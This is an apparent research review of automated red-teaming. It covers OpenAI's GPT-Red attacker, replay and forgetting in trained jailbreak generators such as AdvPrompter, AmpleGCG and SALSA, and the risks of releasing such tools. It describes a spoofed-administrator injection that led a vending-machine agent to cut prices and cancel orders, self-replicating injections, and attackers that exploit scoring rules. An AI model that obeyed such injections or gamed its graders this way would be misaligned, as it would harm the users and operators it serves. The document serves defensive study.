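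A disadvantage of specialized attacks is that a stored collection of them may be weak against the next model, and a developer would then have to run new searches. Wallace and colleagues saved attacks from GPT-Red's training and replayed them on GPT models that had not been part of it. The attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on the earlier GPT-5 models as on later ones.

### How GPT-Red compares with people

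OpenAI rebuilt the scenarios from a late-2025 public contest in which people wrote indirect prompt injections, and used GPT-5.1 as the target. OpenAI's post *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the human attacks.

Much of this gap seems to come from being able to test drafts on the target. When GPT-5.5 wrote attacks without querying the target, it did about as well as the people. It did much better with the testing tool. GPT-Red did better still, and only that last improvement comes from training. Wallace and colleagues add that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not try.

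The researchers also tested GPT-Red on a live AI agent, built by the outside company Andon Labs, that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red first practised on a simulation, then attacked the real agent with a message that falsely appeared to come from a trusted administrator. It achieved all three of its goals: cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, getting the agent to order an item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancelling another customer's order. The test covered only one system, but it shows that an attack found in simulation can work on an agent in everyday use.

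### Training GPT-5.6

OpenAI finished training GPT-Red before using it to write attacks for GPT-5.6's training, and GPT-5.6 was not one of the defenders in GPT-Red's self-play. That step resembles AdvPrompter's single round of safety training. But over several product releases, the process looks more like Active Attacks. Weaker predecessors of GPT-Red helped train earlier models, GPT-Red learned to attack models up to GPT-5.5, and its attacks then helped train GPT-5.6.

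For GPT-5.6, the researchers ran each attack several times against a defender and ranked the attacks by success rate. They trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. They also held out one dataset from each main type of task, and all the agentic coding tasks. GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50% of attacks on these held-out sets, and 89% on the set where it did best.

The table shows the main results converted to attack success rates, so lower is better. The last row comes from OpenAI's July system card for GPT-5.6, a safety report that also includes the model's results on a collection of known injections.

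| Test | Who or what wrote the attacks | Earlier model | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out strong attacks, datasets and coding tasks | GPT-Red | not reported | 11% to just under 50% |
| New attacks on the contest scenarios | GPT-Red, with queries to the target | higher for each release back to GPT-5.3 | under 4% |
| Original contest attacks | People | 13% of scenarios (GPT-5.1) | 0% |
| Text imitating the model's reasoning | A specialized trained attacker | 94.8% (GPT-5.1) | 4.1% |
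| Direct injections | GPT-Red | not reported | 0.05% |
| Search and function-calling injections | OpenAI's test collection | 30.3% (GPT-5.4) | 9.0% |

The contest tested the model alone, without the extra safeguards in OpenAI's products, so its results probably overstate how often the same attacks would work on those products. The 0% excludes one apparent success that a human reviewer found to be a grading error.

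### Why the scores differ so much

The held-out tests include attacks that the researchers selected for their strength, while the 0.05% is an average over all GPT-Red's direct injections, strong and weak. Neither the 0.05% nor the rate of nearly 50% therefore measures how often attacks in general succeed against GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues note that labelling errors and ambiguous tasks make a perfect score impossible on some tests.

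Training on weak attacks and testing on strong ones is a harder test than splitting the attacks at random, because the model can't succeed just by recognizing attacks of the same difficulty. But the attacks were ranked by their success against the defender used for scoring, so an attack that was strong against that model may be weak against GPT-5.6 for reasons unrelated to GPT-5.6's training. Some attacks also reach the top half by luck. An attack that works half the time has a 31% chance of working at least three times out of four, which makes it look stronger than it is.

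Selection also lowers the earlier model's score. The attacks that imitate reasoning came from a training run that specialized in them, and OpenAI reports that they succeeded against GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time. The rise in robustness on this set, from GPT-5.1's 5.2% to 95.9%, therefore measures how well OpenAI fixed one known weakness. The improvement over a newer model than GPT-5.1 is smaller. On OpenAI's hardest direct-injection benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest version, failed one-sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier.

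The rates for new attacks on the contest scenarios are averages per attempt. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) lists average success rates for indirect injections of 3.77% against Sol, and 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, two smaller versions. If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 3.77% success rate would have a 54% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts and an 85% chance in 50. Real attempts aren't independent, so the true figures are probably lower. GPT-Red's 84% against GPT-5.1 is a share of scenarios, so comparing it with 3.77% would exaggerate the improvement.

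The smaller versions may do slightly better because they are less able to carry out a complicated planted task. OpenAI points out that a less capable model is naturally harder to attack. OpenAI also reports that it tested for over-refusal and that GPT-5.6's normal abilities did not suffer, but its post gives no figures for either.

### How much GPT-Red contributed

Wallace and colleagues don't compare GPT-5.6 with an otherwise identical model trained without GPT-Red's attacks. GPT-5.6 differs from GPT-5.1 in many other ways, so the table can't show how much of the improvement came from GPT-Red. The smaller self-play experiment is the best evidence of GPT-Red's contribution.

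The timing of the gains adds some doubt about how much GPT-Red and its forerunners contributed. On OpenAI's test of injections in connected services such as email, robustness rose from 64.9% for GPT-5.1 to 97.1% for GPT-5.2 and 99.8% for GPT-5.4. Wallace and colleagues write that GPT-Red's forerunners contributed attacks from GPT-5.2 onwards, but according to OpenAI's post they started with GPT-5.3. If the post is right, most of the gain on this test came before any of these attackers were used. The gains on the harder search and function-calling test fit GPT-Red's influence better. Robustness on that test rose from 56.8% for GPT-5.2 to 69.7% for GPT-5.4 and 91.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

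Another problem is that the same family of attackers supplied both the training attacks and most of the tests, so GPT-5.6 may have learned to recognize patterns common to these attackers' attacks. The held-out tasks reduce the risk that it memorized particular scenarios, but the attacks on those tasks still come from the same family.

Human attacks are a useful check, but the ones in these tests were not very demanding. The contest attacks had succeeded in only 13% of scenarios against the older GPT-5.1, and the attackers had no chance to adapt them to GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues also report an improvement on Tensor Trust, a set of human attacks from an online game about protecting a password, but those attacks are even older.

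GPT-Red could query GPT-5.6 during the tests and adapt each attack to it, which is a stronger test than replaying old attacks. But GPT-Red had trained only against defenders up to GPT-5.5. Wallace and colleagues don't report training a new attacker against the finished GPT-5.6. AdvPrompter recovered part of its success in that kind of test.

Some of the direct attacks also exploited the scoring rules instead of the defender. In one published example, the defender's instructions banned emojis and symbols, so the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the scoring program counted the Chinese characters as a violation. Wallace and colleagues say such tricks were common among their attackers. A defender trained on these cases learns to satisfy the scoring program, which may have little to do with security.

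### Jailbreaks, images and long conversations

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks, images and conversations with several messages. In July, OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol against jailbreak attackers that adapt over a conversation, and found it about as robust as GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card for updated versions released in August, again describes jailbreak resistance as comparable to that of recent models. OpenAI calls these results directional because it was still changing the test, and the defender scores only if both the model and the judge perform well on every attempt.

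The large gains against injections did not bring a clear gain against jailbreaks, probably because resisting an injection depends on working out whose instructions to follow, while resisting a jailbreak depends on recognizing harmful content.

To attack through images, the attacker uses OpenAI's image generator to make a picture that fits the scene, such as a receipt, and contains instructions. If the picture replaces an original, it has to keep the facts that the user's task depends on. Wallace and colleagues show examples of these attacks but don't report their success rates separately.

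### GPT-6 Astra and newer tests

OpenAI used the method again for its next major model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that robustness to indirect injections rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the attack success rate fell about 18-fold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. At that rate, an attacker making 50 independent attempts would have a 10% chance of succeeding at least once. Robustness to direct injections reached 99.99%. OpenAI also retired its two older injection tests because recent models had almost stopped failing them.

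The jailbreak tests for Astra address one weakness of the GPT-5.6 evidence. Half the prompts in the fixed test sets came from an attacker that produced none of the training data. The attackers in the conversation test were also held out, and OpenAI describes them as quite different from those used in training. Astra improved on earlier models in both tests. OpenAI cautions that its older models score poorly on the fixed sets partly because attackers wrote those prompts to break those models.

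Scores this high could slow further training of both attacker and defender. Wallace and colleagues expect each more robust model to help train a stronger attacker, which will then help train the next model. But the attacker learns from successful attacks, and at 99.99% robustness only one attempt in 10,000 succeeds. Keeping older, weaker defenders in the training population makes success easier, though the attacker may then learn to exploit weaknesses that newer models no longer have. Giving the attacker new goals is another way to find failures.

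OpenAI found a new kind of failure that way in June 2026, an injection that makes an agent copy the injected text into its own emails or files, where another agent might read it. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, compares it to a computer worm, but notes that it appeared only in simulations and that OpenAI's examples show one agent copying the text, not a chain of infected agents. The attacker tried copying because OpenAI had added it to the attacker's goals, according to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), a Chinese news report. The email and file attacks came from an attacker based on GPT-5.4-mini and worked on models of the same kind, so they don't show whether GPT-5.6 had the weakness.

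OpenAI has since added copying to GPT-Red's training goals and expects future models to resist it better. Cross cites outside commentators who doubt that training alone will be enough and recommend limiting which agents can send messages or change files. TechRepublic notes that the GPT-5.6 results come from OpenAI's own tests and need independent confirmation. For Astra, OpenAI also ran injection tests with Gray Swan, a company that builds its own automated attack tools. Attackers developed outside OpenAI are less likely to use the same kinds of attacks as GPT-Red, so testing with them better shows whether the defence works against other attacks.

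## How replay, training order and forgetting shape an attacker

A trained attacker usually finds its attacks over many hours or days, often against a defender that keeps changing. Each update to the attacker can weaken what it learned earlier. To limit this, developers can replay old attacks, change the order of training or keep training against old opponents. The main systems differ widely in their approach.

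| System | Past attacks used in training | What determines the order |
|---|---|---|
| AmpleGCG | A fixed collection of successful suffixes | The collection is complete before training starts |
| AdvPrompter | Up to 256 suffixes, favouring successful ones with low loss | The search improves along with the attacker |
| Two-phase GFlowNet | High-reward prompts, then every saved prompt that passes a filter | The attacker's own discoveries |
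| Active Attacks | Prompts from the current round, then prompts from all rounds | Safety tuning closes the easier routes first |
| Tava's attacker | Only the latest batch | The defender learns after every two attacker updates |
| GPT-Red | New attempts against many defenders, including past models | The mix of tasks and the defenders' progress |

### How a network forgets

A neural network stores everything it has learned in the same weights, so training on new examples can damage its performance on old ones. Let g_new be the gradient of the loss on the new examples and g_old the gradient on the old ones. After a small training step of size η on the new examples, the old loss changes by about

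ΔL_old ≈ −η (g_old · g_new)

If the two sets of examples call for similar changes to the weights, the dot product is positive and the old loss falls too. If they call for opposite changes, the old loss rises. Replay mixes old examples into training. If they have weight r relative to the new ones, the change becomes

ΔL_old ≈ −η (g_old · g_new + r |g_old|²)

The added term always pushes the old loss down. If the dot product is −2 and |g_old|² is 10, any r above 0.2 stops the old loss from rising.

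A changing defender makes forgetting more likely because attacks that used to work stop working. Suppose an attacker writes attack A 60% of the time, and the defender then learns to refuse A. Reinforcement learning makes A less likely each time it fails. If A's probability drops to 0.1%, a batch of 16 attempts has a 1.6% chance of including it. If a later defender became vulnerable to A again, such a batch would probably not reveal it.

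Dropping A makes sense against the current defender, but it is a loss if the developer wants to test other models or if the defender's resistance to A fades.

A stored attack may no longer work after the defender changes, so Active Attacks empties its replay buffer whenever that happens. Developers could instead rerun the stored attacks on the current defender and rescore them, which takes one reply and one verdict per attack but no new search.

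### What AdvPrompter's buffer leaves out

AdvPrompter trains against a fixed target model, so its stored suffixes don't go out of date. It can still forget how to attack one request while training on others. Paulus and colleagues use a replay buffer to get more out of each search and to keep training examples varied. The buffer prioritizes suffixes that jailbreak the target model and have a low loss.

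The buffer holds 256 suffixes, each for one request, but the training set contains 312 requests (60% of AdvBench's 520). At least 56 requests (18%) therefore have no suffix in the buffer at any time.

The real number is probably higher, because one request can take up several places in the buffer. Each pass through the training set produces 312 new suffixes. Suppose a third of the requests (104) are easy, and the search finds a successful suffix for each on every pass. After three passes, those requests have produced 312 successes, more than enough to fill the buffer. The buffer could then contain no suffixes for the other 208 requests.

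The priority rule makes this worse for hard requests. It compares suffixes across requests, so the best suffix for a hard request can lose its place in the buffer to a mediocre suffix for an easy one. The attacker makes eight updates from the buffer after each batch of searches, so a suffix that doesn't stay there has little influence on training. Even if the priorities affected only which suffixes the program draws, and not which it discards, the attacker would still get less practice on hard requests.

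This bias follows from the rule and the sizes, but its effect on the trained attacker is uncertain. SALSA's results suggest that many suffixes work without being tailored to a request, so practice on easy requests may also help with hard ones. AdvPrompter's low success on Llama-2-7B-Chat isn't clear evidence that the bias does harm, because the search found few good suffixes for that model.

### Reserving places in the buffer

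A buffer could instead reserve space for each request. *Rooted Absorbed Prefix Trajectory Balance with Submodular Replay for GFlowNet Training* (2026) describes such a buffer for general GFlowNet training. The buffer keeps up to 200 high-reward answers per prompt and rejects a near copy of a stored answer unless the new one has a higher reward.

A buffer with 200 places for each of AdvPrompter's 312 requests would hold at most 62,400 suffixes. At 30 tokens per suffix, that is under two million tokens, or a few megabytes of text, so storage is no reason to keep the buffer small.

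A replay buffer that reserves a place for every training request would probably contain many failed suffixes. After ordinary training against Llama-2, AdvPrompter succeeded within ten attempts on 17.6% of its training requests, or about 55 of the 312, though the search may have solved some others. Imitating failed suffixes could help if they bring the target model closer to agreeing, as ProAdvPrompter's exploration stage assumes, or it could teach the attacker to produce more suffixes that fail.

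One compromise is to control how often training draws each kind of example. The GFlowNet buffer with reserved places draws a fixed share of each replay batch from the highest-reward answers and the rest from the other answers. A developer could do the same with AdvPrompter by drawing some examples from the best suffixes overall and some from requests it has rarely trained on.

The choice of replayed examples can matter even when the amount of replay stays the same. *Amnesia* (2026) studies an insider who controls only which stored examples a model replays and tries to make it forget as much as possible. It covers continual learning in general, so applying it to trained attackers is an inference.

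*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) provides a rare controlled test of replay in an attacker. Its system, QDRT, reserves a cell in the replay buffer for each of the 154 combinations of 14 harm categories and 11 attack styles, such as role play or slang. When a cell is full, a new prompt replaces the least toxic one in it only if the new prompt scores higher. The earlier GFlowNet buffer rejects near copies and then discards the lowest-quality prompt overall, so a common kind of attack can push out a rare one.

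Wang and colleagues tested the buffer alone by training groups of GFlowNet attackers with and without the reserved cells, against GPT-2, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-2-2B. The reserved cells increased the share of cells covered and the total toxicity score of the best prompts across all cells. The attackers' training loss was the same, so this is good evidence that replay can change what an attacker learns.

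The measure favours the new buffer, though, because it counts the same cells that the buffer protects. When Wang and colleagues had a separate model relabel the attack styles for the full system, QDRT kept its lead. Against Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 96.2 out of a possible 154, compared with 71.7 for the GFlowNet. But the full system also specifies which kind of prompt each attacker should write, so this check doesn't isolate the buffer's effect. The buffer test also doesn't show whether reserving space for each request would help AdvPrompter.

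### Random replay and newest-first replay

Random replay trains the generator more times in total on each old attack than on each new one. Suppose each round adds 100 attacks, and training then draws 100 at random from everything found so far. By the end of round ten, training has drawn an attack from round one about 2.9 times on average (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10) and an attack from round ten 0.1 times. If training draws only the newest attacks, it draws each about once in its own round and never again.

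In *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony*, Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues (2025) train an attacker on both new and old prompts. Several copies of the attacker search for prompts and send them to a shared buffer, while a separate process samples from the buffer for training. Some samples favour the newest prompts, and others favour those with high rewards. When the buffer is full, it drops the oldest prompts, whereas the GFlowNet buffer it replaces drops those with the lowest reward.

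One experiment compared two settings against Llama-3.1-8B. With 60% of draws aimed at the newest prompts and a buffer of 130,000 prompts, the attacker succeeded 98.1% of the time and its prompts had an average embedding distance of 0.35. With 50% and a buffer of 150,000, success fell to 94.8% and the distance rose to 0.37. More old data may therefore have made the attacker's prompts slightly more varied but less successful. The experiment changed the buffer size and the share of new prompts together, so we can't separate their effects.

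The comparison with the original GFlowNet is also inconclusive. The original had less variety than either new setting against Llama-3.1-8B (a distance of 0.32), but more in a smaller test on GPT-2 (0.65, compared with 0.42 to 0.49). The new system also used more GPUs and searched in parallel, so the difference in discarding rules is only one of several possible explanations for these results.

Bartoldson and colleagues ran a cleaner test on writing summaries, changing only the share of draws aimed at new examples. A larger reward model preferred the trained model's summaries 67% of the time when that share was 40%, 82% at 50% and 80% at 60%, so raising the share clearly helped at first but not always. Summaries don't face a defender that learns to block them, so the best share for an attacker could be quite different.

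### Easy to hard, by design or because of the defender

Developers sometimes train an attacker on easier problems first, as in AdvPrompter's warm start against Vicuna-13B. The warm start helped a great deal on Llama-2-7B-Chat but made little difference on the easier Vicuna-7B, so it seems most useful when the attacker would otherwise find few successes to learn from.

The warm-started attacker also got extra searches and training, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training order. A fairer comparison would give another attacker the same searches and training against Vicuna-13B and Llama-2, but mix the two targets or reverse their order.

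In Active Attacks, by Yun and colleagues, and in the self-play experiments of Wallace and colleagues, the training order arises because the defender learns to block the easy attacks. This order depends on what the attacker happens to find, so it doesn't reliably run from easy to hard. If the attacker finds a complicated attack early, the defender may learn to block it before a simpler one. A defender that learns too quickly can also remove every source of reward before the attacker has learned anything, as happened in early AdvGRPO experiments.

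*CoDeL* (2026) trains defences against indirect prompt injection over ten rounds. It shows the two sides more clearly by freezing one at a time.

| Which side learns | Attack success at the start | Attack success later |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 29.4% | 3.2% in the last round |
| Defender only | 40.4% | 4.5% within three rounds |
| Attacker only | 27.3% | 66.2% |

When only the defender learned, it mastered a fixed set of injections so quickly that it had little left to learn in later rounds. When both learned, the attacker's success rate also fell, probably because the defender got stronger rather than because the attacker forgot, since the attacker improved a great deal when the defender stayed fixed. The success rate against the current defender isn't enough to tell whether the attacker has become weaker, because it also falls when the defender improves.

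Active Attacks resets the attacker after each round, deliberately erasing what it learned. The order of the rounds still determines which prompts enter the permanent collection, but the final attacker doesn't learn them in that order, so later rounds can't overwrite what it learned from earlier ones. Yun and colleagues describe replay as crucial for preventing forgetting, but their comparison with an ordinary GFlowNet doesn't test this because it changes the defender, the resets and the buffer at once.

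None of these experiments compares attackers trained on the same attacks in different orders. A developer could do so by saving every attack from one run, then training identical attackers on them in the original order, in reverse and at random. For now, the case for easy-to-hard training rests mostly on the warm start and on research into other kinds of learning.

### Whether attackers actually forget

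A direct test of forgetting requires saved copies, or checkpoints, of both players. Let S(A_t, D_j) be the success rate of the attacker saved at time t against the defender saved at time j. The attacker's loss of ability against that defender is

F_j = (best S(A_s, D_j) for any earlier time s) − S(A_t, D_j)

A positive value means an earlier attacker did better against the same defender. Measuring success against a fixed defender avoids the confusion in the CoDeL results.

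Wallace and colleagues made this kind of comparison for GPT-Red's self-play method. They tested successive attackers against earlier and later defenders on a task where the attacker tries to make the defender break a higher-priority instruction. With few exceptions, later attackers were better against all the defenders, so F was zero or negative in most cases. This is the best direct evidence that an attacker can keep learning against a changing defender without becoming worse against old ones.

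The comparison measures success, which can stay high even when the attacker forgets particular attacks. Suppose attack A works only on an early defender, while attack B works on both early and late ones. An attacker that replaces A with B does just as well against the early defender, although it no longer writes A. GPT-Red can also query a defender before submitting an attack, so it may rediscover a method it would not try first. A stricter test would record which kinds of attack each checkpoint can still produce.

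In Tava's experiments, the attacker trained only on its latest attacks, with no replay, while the defender kept changing. It still became much more successful against the original defender, so it mainly lost variety.

Lost diversity sometimes came back. In one run, diversity fell to 66% of its starting level after 16 updates, recovered to 83% two updates later, and then fell again. In two of the runs, it first rose to 141% and 166% of its starting level. A single checkpoint can therefore be misleading about how much diversity an attacker has lost.

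Training without replay is also biased against hard requests. Tava's attacker learns through GRPO, so a request contributes nothing to the update if all 16 attacks on it fail. Only 39% of requests contributed at the start of training, compared with 89% at the end. AdvPrompter's bias comes instead from its buffer, which ranks suffixes for hard requests low.

In Tava's program, attacks with the most common opening succeeded 5 to 16 percentage points more often than the others, which suggests that the reward itself encouraged repetition. Replaying only the most successful attacks could make the narrowing worse. The way the program selected attacks for training probably didn't cause the narrowing. The program drew up to 512 useful attacks at random from each batch, and Tava found that this limit had little effect on diversity. Halving the attacker's learning rate also made little difference.

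Evidence from attackers trained against fixed defenders is harder to interpret. Wallace and colleagues don't show the data behind their finding that these attackers generalize worse, and such an attacker may have specialized from the start rather than forgotten a broader ability. Padmakumar and colleagues' results are more suggestive of forgetting, because success on some goals outside the training set peaked early and then fell.

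*DARWIN* (2026) argues that repeatedly fine-tuning an attacker may make it forget methods that used to work. It avoids this problem by keeping a written pool of attack strategies instead, adding effective ones and removing redundant ones. Its attacks succeeded more than 92% of the time against defenders from two projects that fine-tune their attackers. This shows that those defenders still had weaknesses, but not that the projects' attackers had forgotten anything.

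### Keeping past opponents

When both the attacker and the defender forget, they can cycle through the same strategies without making lasting progress, even though each update improves results against the current opponent. Suppose a defender can resist only the attack it trained on most recently. The attacker uses A, and the defender learns to resist A but becomes vulnerable to B. The attacker then switches to B, the defender learns to resist B, and A works again.

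Training against a population of past players prevents this, because a defender that faces both the old attacker that uses A and the new one that uses B has to resist both. Likewise, an attacker that faces old and new defenders still gets rewarded for attacks that the newest defender resists. Wallace and colleagues name a 2023 project by Ma and colleagues, which keeps such populations, as one of the closest forerunners of their work.

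GPT-Red's training includes past production models. OpenAI also mixes in ordinary training tasks so that the attacker stays good at following instructions and coding. Mixing in these tasks is also a kind of replay, but it protects general abilities rather than particular attacks.

*FORK* (2026) keeps every checkpoint of both the attacker and the defender because training only against the latest opponent can reopen old weaknesses. It chooses opponents by maximin, a rule that judges a player by its worst result. Both sides learn by adding lessons to written libraries, so this kind of cycling can be a concern even when the networks' weights never change.

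The disadvantage is the amount of computation. Ten attackers and ten defenders make 100 pairs, and each pair has to play enough times to give a reliable score. Developers can reduce the computation by keeping only the opponents that still expose a weakness, but an opponent that seems redundant now may become useful again if the defender forgets how to resist it.

### When the defender forgets old attacks

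The defender's training raises the same question about which old attacks to keep. MART, a system from 2023, was an early example of alternating between training an attacker and training its target over multiple rounds. If each new round's attacks rarely succeeded, that would show that the target resists the latest attacks, but a developer also has to rerun attacks from earlier rounds to detect whether the target has forgotten how to resist them.

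*Autonomous Cyber Resilience via a Co-Evolutionary Arms Race* (2025) describes a replay scheme for a cyberattack detector, not a language model. Half of each training batch is normal data, 20% is new attacks, 10% is variants of those attacks and 20% is a random sample of all earlier ones. Because the share for earlier attacks is fixed, each earlier round gets less of the batch as the history grows. After ten earlier rounds of equal size, each gets 2%. That may be enough if the rounds contain similar attacks, but a rare attack from an early round could almost disappear from the training data.

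Active Attacks avoids this dilution of old rounds by training on the prompts from all rounds together in its final safety tuning. Yun and colleagues do this partly so that the defender doesn't depend on the order of the attacks.

A defender can also forget how to answer harmless requests. To guard against this, Tava trains the defender in each round on up to 32 harmless requests alongside up to 64 successful attacks. After 12 rounds, the three defenders refused two, zero and one more of 56 harmless test requests than before. The test is small, and it doesn't show how the defenders would handle harmless requests that look suspicious, because it used only ordinary requests.

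## Releasing trained attackers: benefits, risks and access rules

A team that trains an attacker to make models safer also has to decide who else may use it, because the same attacker can help a small developer test a model or help someone misuse one.

### What a team can release

A team can publish its paper, code, attacks and trained attacker separately. It can also keep the attacker on its own servers and let others query it.

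| Release | What a defender gains | What it saves an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | The method, and a reason to test for the weakness | The work of inventing the method |
| Code | A way to train an attacker against the defender's own model | Most of the programming, but not the computing |
| Collection of attacks | Examples for tests, filters and safety training | The search for attacks |
| Trained attacker | New attacks within seconds or minutes | The search, the training and most of the skill |
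| Access through a service | New attacks without a GPU | The same, but the host can log requests, limit them and close accounts |

A user with only AmpleGCG's code would still need about 540 hours of search to rebuild its training data. A published collection of suffixes removes that step, as it did for Rajput and Subramanyam when they trained SALSA.

Releasing training code probably helps defenders more than attackers when the target is a closed model. AdvPrompter's training uses the probabilities that the target model assigns to chosen text, which the model's developer has and an outsider usually lacks. An outsider can train against an open model instead, but the attacks often don't transfer. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025) found that GCG suffixes failed on many of the models they tested. Suffixes made for Llama-2-7B-Chat did not reliably work even on the 13-billion-parameter version.

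A trained attacker mainly helps people who can't train their own. It may be of little use to a defender whose model differs from the one the attacker was trained against. For example, the version of AmpleGCG trained on suffixes for Vicuna never succeeded against Llama-2-7B-Chat.

### What the teams chose

Liao and Sun decided not to put AmpleGCG's trained generator online, because malicious users could quickly use it to attack both open and closed models. They did publish their search code, reasoning that it added little risk when GCG's code was already public. Researchers can apply for the generator on the project's page, and Liao and Sun decide each case. In August 2024 they began offering millions of GCG suffixes in the same way, along with the evaluation results. They argued that models should be robust to gibberish as well as to natural language.

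The AmpleGCG-Plus paper is less consistent. In the abstract, Kumar and colleagues write that they "publicly release" the model and its training data. Later they describe a controlled release, in which applicants must state their research affiliation and intended use. They call the risk low, partly because the AmpleGCG models were already public. But according to the project's page, people had to apply for those models too.

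Both generators come with Responsible AI Licences, which allow sharing but forbid certain harmful uses. AdvPrompter's source code is public under a licence that forbids commercial use. These terms give the developers legal grounds to object to misuse, but an anonymous criminal is unlikely to obey them. The ban on commercial use may do more to stop security companies from testing their customers' models with the code than to stop criminals from using it.

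Rajput and Subramanyam supplied sample code with the SALSA paper and promise to release the full implementation, with restricted access, once the paper is accepted. They plan to share the trained generator and its data only for academic research, to make casual use harder. A skilled programmer could probably build something similar, since the training suffixes are public and the network is small, so the restriction mostly stops people who wouldn't build one themselves.

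OpenAI has the strictest policy. In its post on GPT-Red, it describes the model as internal-only and says that separating it from deployed models keeps its malicious abilities away from attackers. Wallace and colleagues print some of its attacks in their paper but announce no release of the model or code. GPT-Red would also be more useful to a novice than a suffix generator, because it can attack unfamiliar systems and can be steered towards a particular strategy with a few examples or some general advice. OpenAI also has a commercial reason for secrecy, because GPT-Red started from the weights of GPT-5.5.

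### The case for openness

Open releases let other teams check results. Kumar and colleagues trained their own AdvPrompter and tested it on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. With 200 prompts per request, it succeeded on only 4% of requests against each model. They also found that its suffixes for Llama-2-7B-Chat could look unnatural, although AdvPrompter is designed to write readable text.

Outsiders can't check GPT-Red's results in this way, but they can test the models it helped to train. Governments already do some of this testing. OpenAI gave CAISI, a US government centre for AI testing, early access to ChatGPT Agent, and CAISI later looked for vulnerabilities in the released version. Such tests show how secure a product is, but not how good the company's own attacker is. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) discusses the wider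 problem that outside researchers may not get enough access for important safety work when companies restrict their models.

Releasing a trained attacker also helps defenders with small budgets. Without one, a small team might need hundreds of hours of search to collect enough training prompts, and might skip adversarial training.

*Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026) releases 77 test prompts and four mock applications so that developers can measure their own defences against a shared baseline. The release does not include the program that runs the tests. The paper argues that the benefit to defenders outweighs the small help to a sophisticated attacker.

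Sophisticated attackers gain the least from any release, because they could do most of the work themselves. Liao and Sun argue that a committed team would eventually find their method, but this applies only to attackers who could do that work. A release is better judged by how much it helps someone who couldn't, or wouldn't. The 77 prompts would probably help such a person very little, since they use known techniques and target mock applications. A trained generator could help them much more.

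### Whether a faster generator adds risk

Rajput and Subramanyam argue that the weakness SALSA exploits exists independently of their work, and that SALSA is a more efficient way to study it. Both points are true, but releasing SALSA could still add risk, because the risk also depends on how many people can exploit the weakness and how often they do.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) proposes a more useful test: whether a release only documents a weakness or materially reduces the effort, expertise or resources needed to exploit it. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a benchmark of 430 software-security tasks, similarly looks at how much more work someone would need to turn an AI model's answer into a harmful capability.

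Suppose 1,000 people want a harmful answer. Ten would spend an hour and rent a GPU to get it, and 200 would spend a minute. Reducing the effort from an hour to a minute raises the number of likely attackers from 10 to 200, even though the target model's weakness hasn't changed. Reducing it from AmpleGCG-Plus's 3.46 seconds to SALSA's 0.041 seconds would probably add no attackers.

That comparison assumes the attacker already has AmpleGCG-Plus, which is available only by application. Someone whose application is rejected may have to use GCG instead, which is slow and needs a GPU, an open model and some technical skill. An open release of SALSA would save that person a lot of effort. Besides its speed advantage, SALSA succeeded on about twice as many requests as AmpleGCG-Plus against GPT-4o.

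Many attackers have easier options than GCG. With Llama-2-7B-Chat, repeating a request is often enough, and people can download open models whose safety training someone has removed. A generator adds little risk from attackers who are satisfied with those models' answers. It adds more risk when an attacker needs a stronger, closed model, but only if it works better than the readable jailbreaks that people share online.

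The SALSA and AmpleGCG papers compare their generators with other attack programs, so they don't measure this added risk. To measure it directly, researchers could give some novices a generator and others only ordinary internet access, then compare how many in each group obtained a useful harmful answer and how long it took. They could use harmless stand-ins for the dangerous questions.

### From writing attacks to submitting them

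GCG does most of its computing before the attacker submits anything. A trained generator writes attacks almost for free, but each one is more likely to fail, so the attacker has to submit more of them. Let w be the time needed to write an attack, q the time needed to submit it and check the reply, and p the chance that it succeeds. The average time per success is then

T = (w + q) / p

In the SALSA tests on Llama-2-13B-Chat, a GCG suffix took 367 seconds to generate and succeeded 22% of the time, while a SALSA suffix took almost no time and succeeded 5% of the time. If each submission takes five seconds, GCG needs about 28 minutes per success and SALSA needs less than two. The two methods are equally fast at 108 seconds per submission, and GCG is faster if submissions take longer. These estimates treat all requests as equally hard. They also favour GCG because it searched on the target model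 itself, which it couldn't do with a closed model.

Closed models can require far more submissions. With 100 suffixes per request, SALSA succeeded on 45% of requests to GPT-4o. If every suffix had the same independent chance of working, that chance would be about 0.6%, and a success would take about 170 submissions on average. Researchers also have to pay for these calls. Kumar and colleagues tested the GPT models on only 50 requests because a single request can take hundreds of calls.

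Every submission also gives the service a chance to detect the attack. Suppose a classifier catches each attack with probability d, and the service blocks that attack and closes the account. If the attacker keeps trying, the chance of succeeding before losing the account is

S = (1 − d)p / (d + (1 − d)p)

| Success rate of each attempt, if not caught | Classifier catches 10% | Classifier catches 50% |
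|---|---|---|
| 22% | 66% | 18% |
| 5% | 31% | 5% |
| 0.6% | 5% | 0.6% |

Even a weak classifier is therefore a serious obstacle to an attack that needs many attempts. A service has to wait for several warnings before closing an account, because ordinary users also trigger false alarms. If the classifier wrongly flags one ordinary prompt in 1,000, a user who sends 1,000 prompts has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. Waiting for several warnings still lets the service tell attackers from ordinary users. At a 50% detection rate, 100 attacks produce about 50 warnings, while 100 ordinary prompts produce an average of 0.1.

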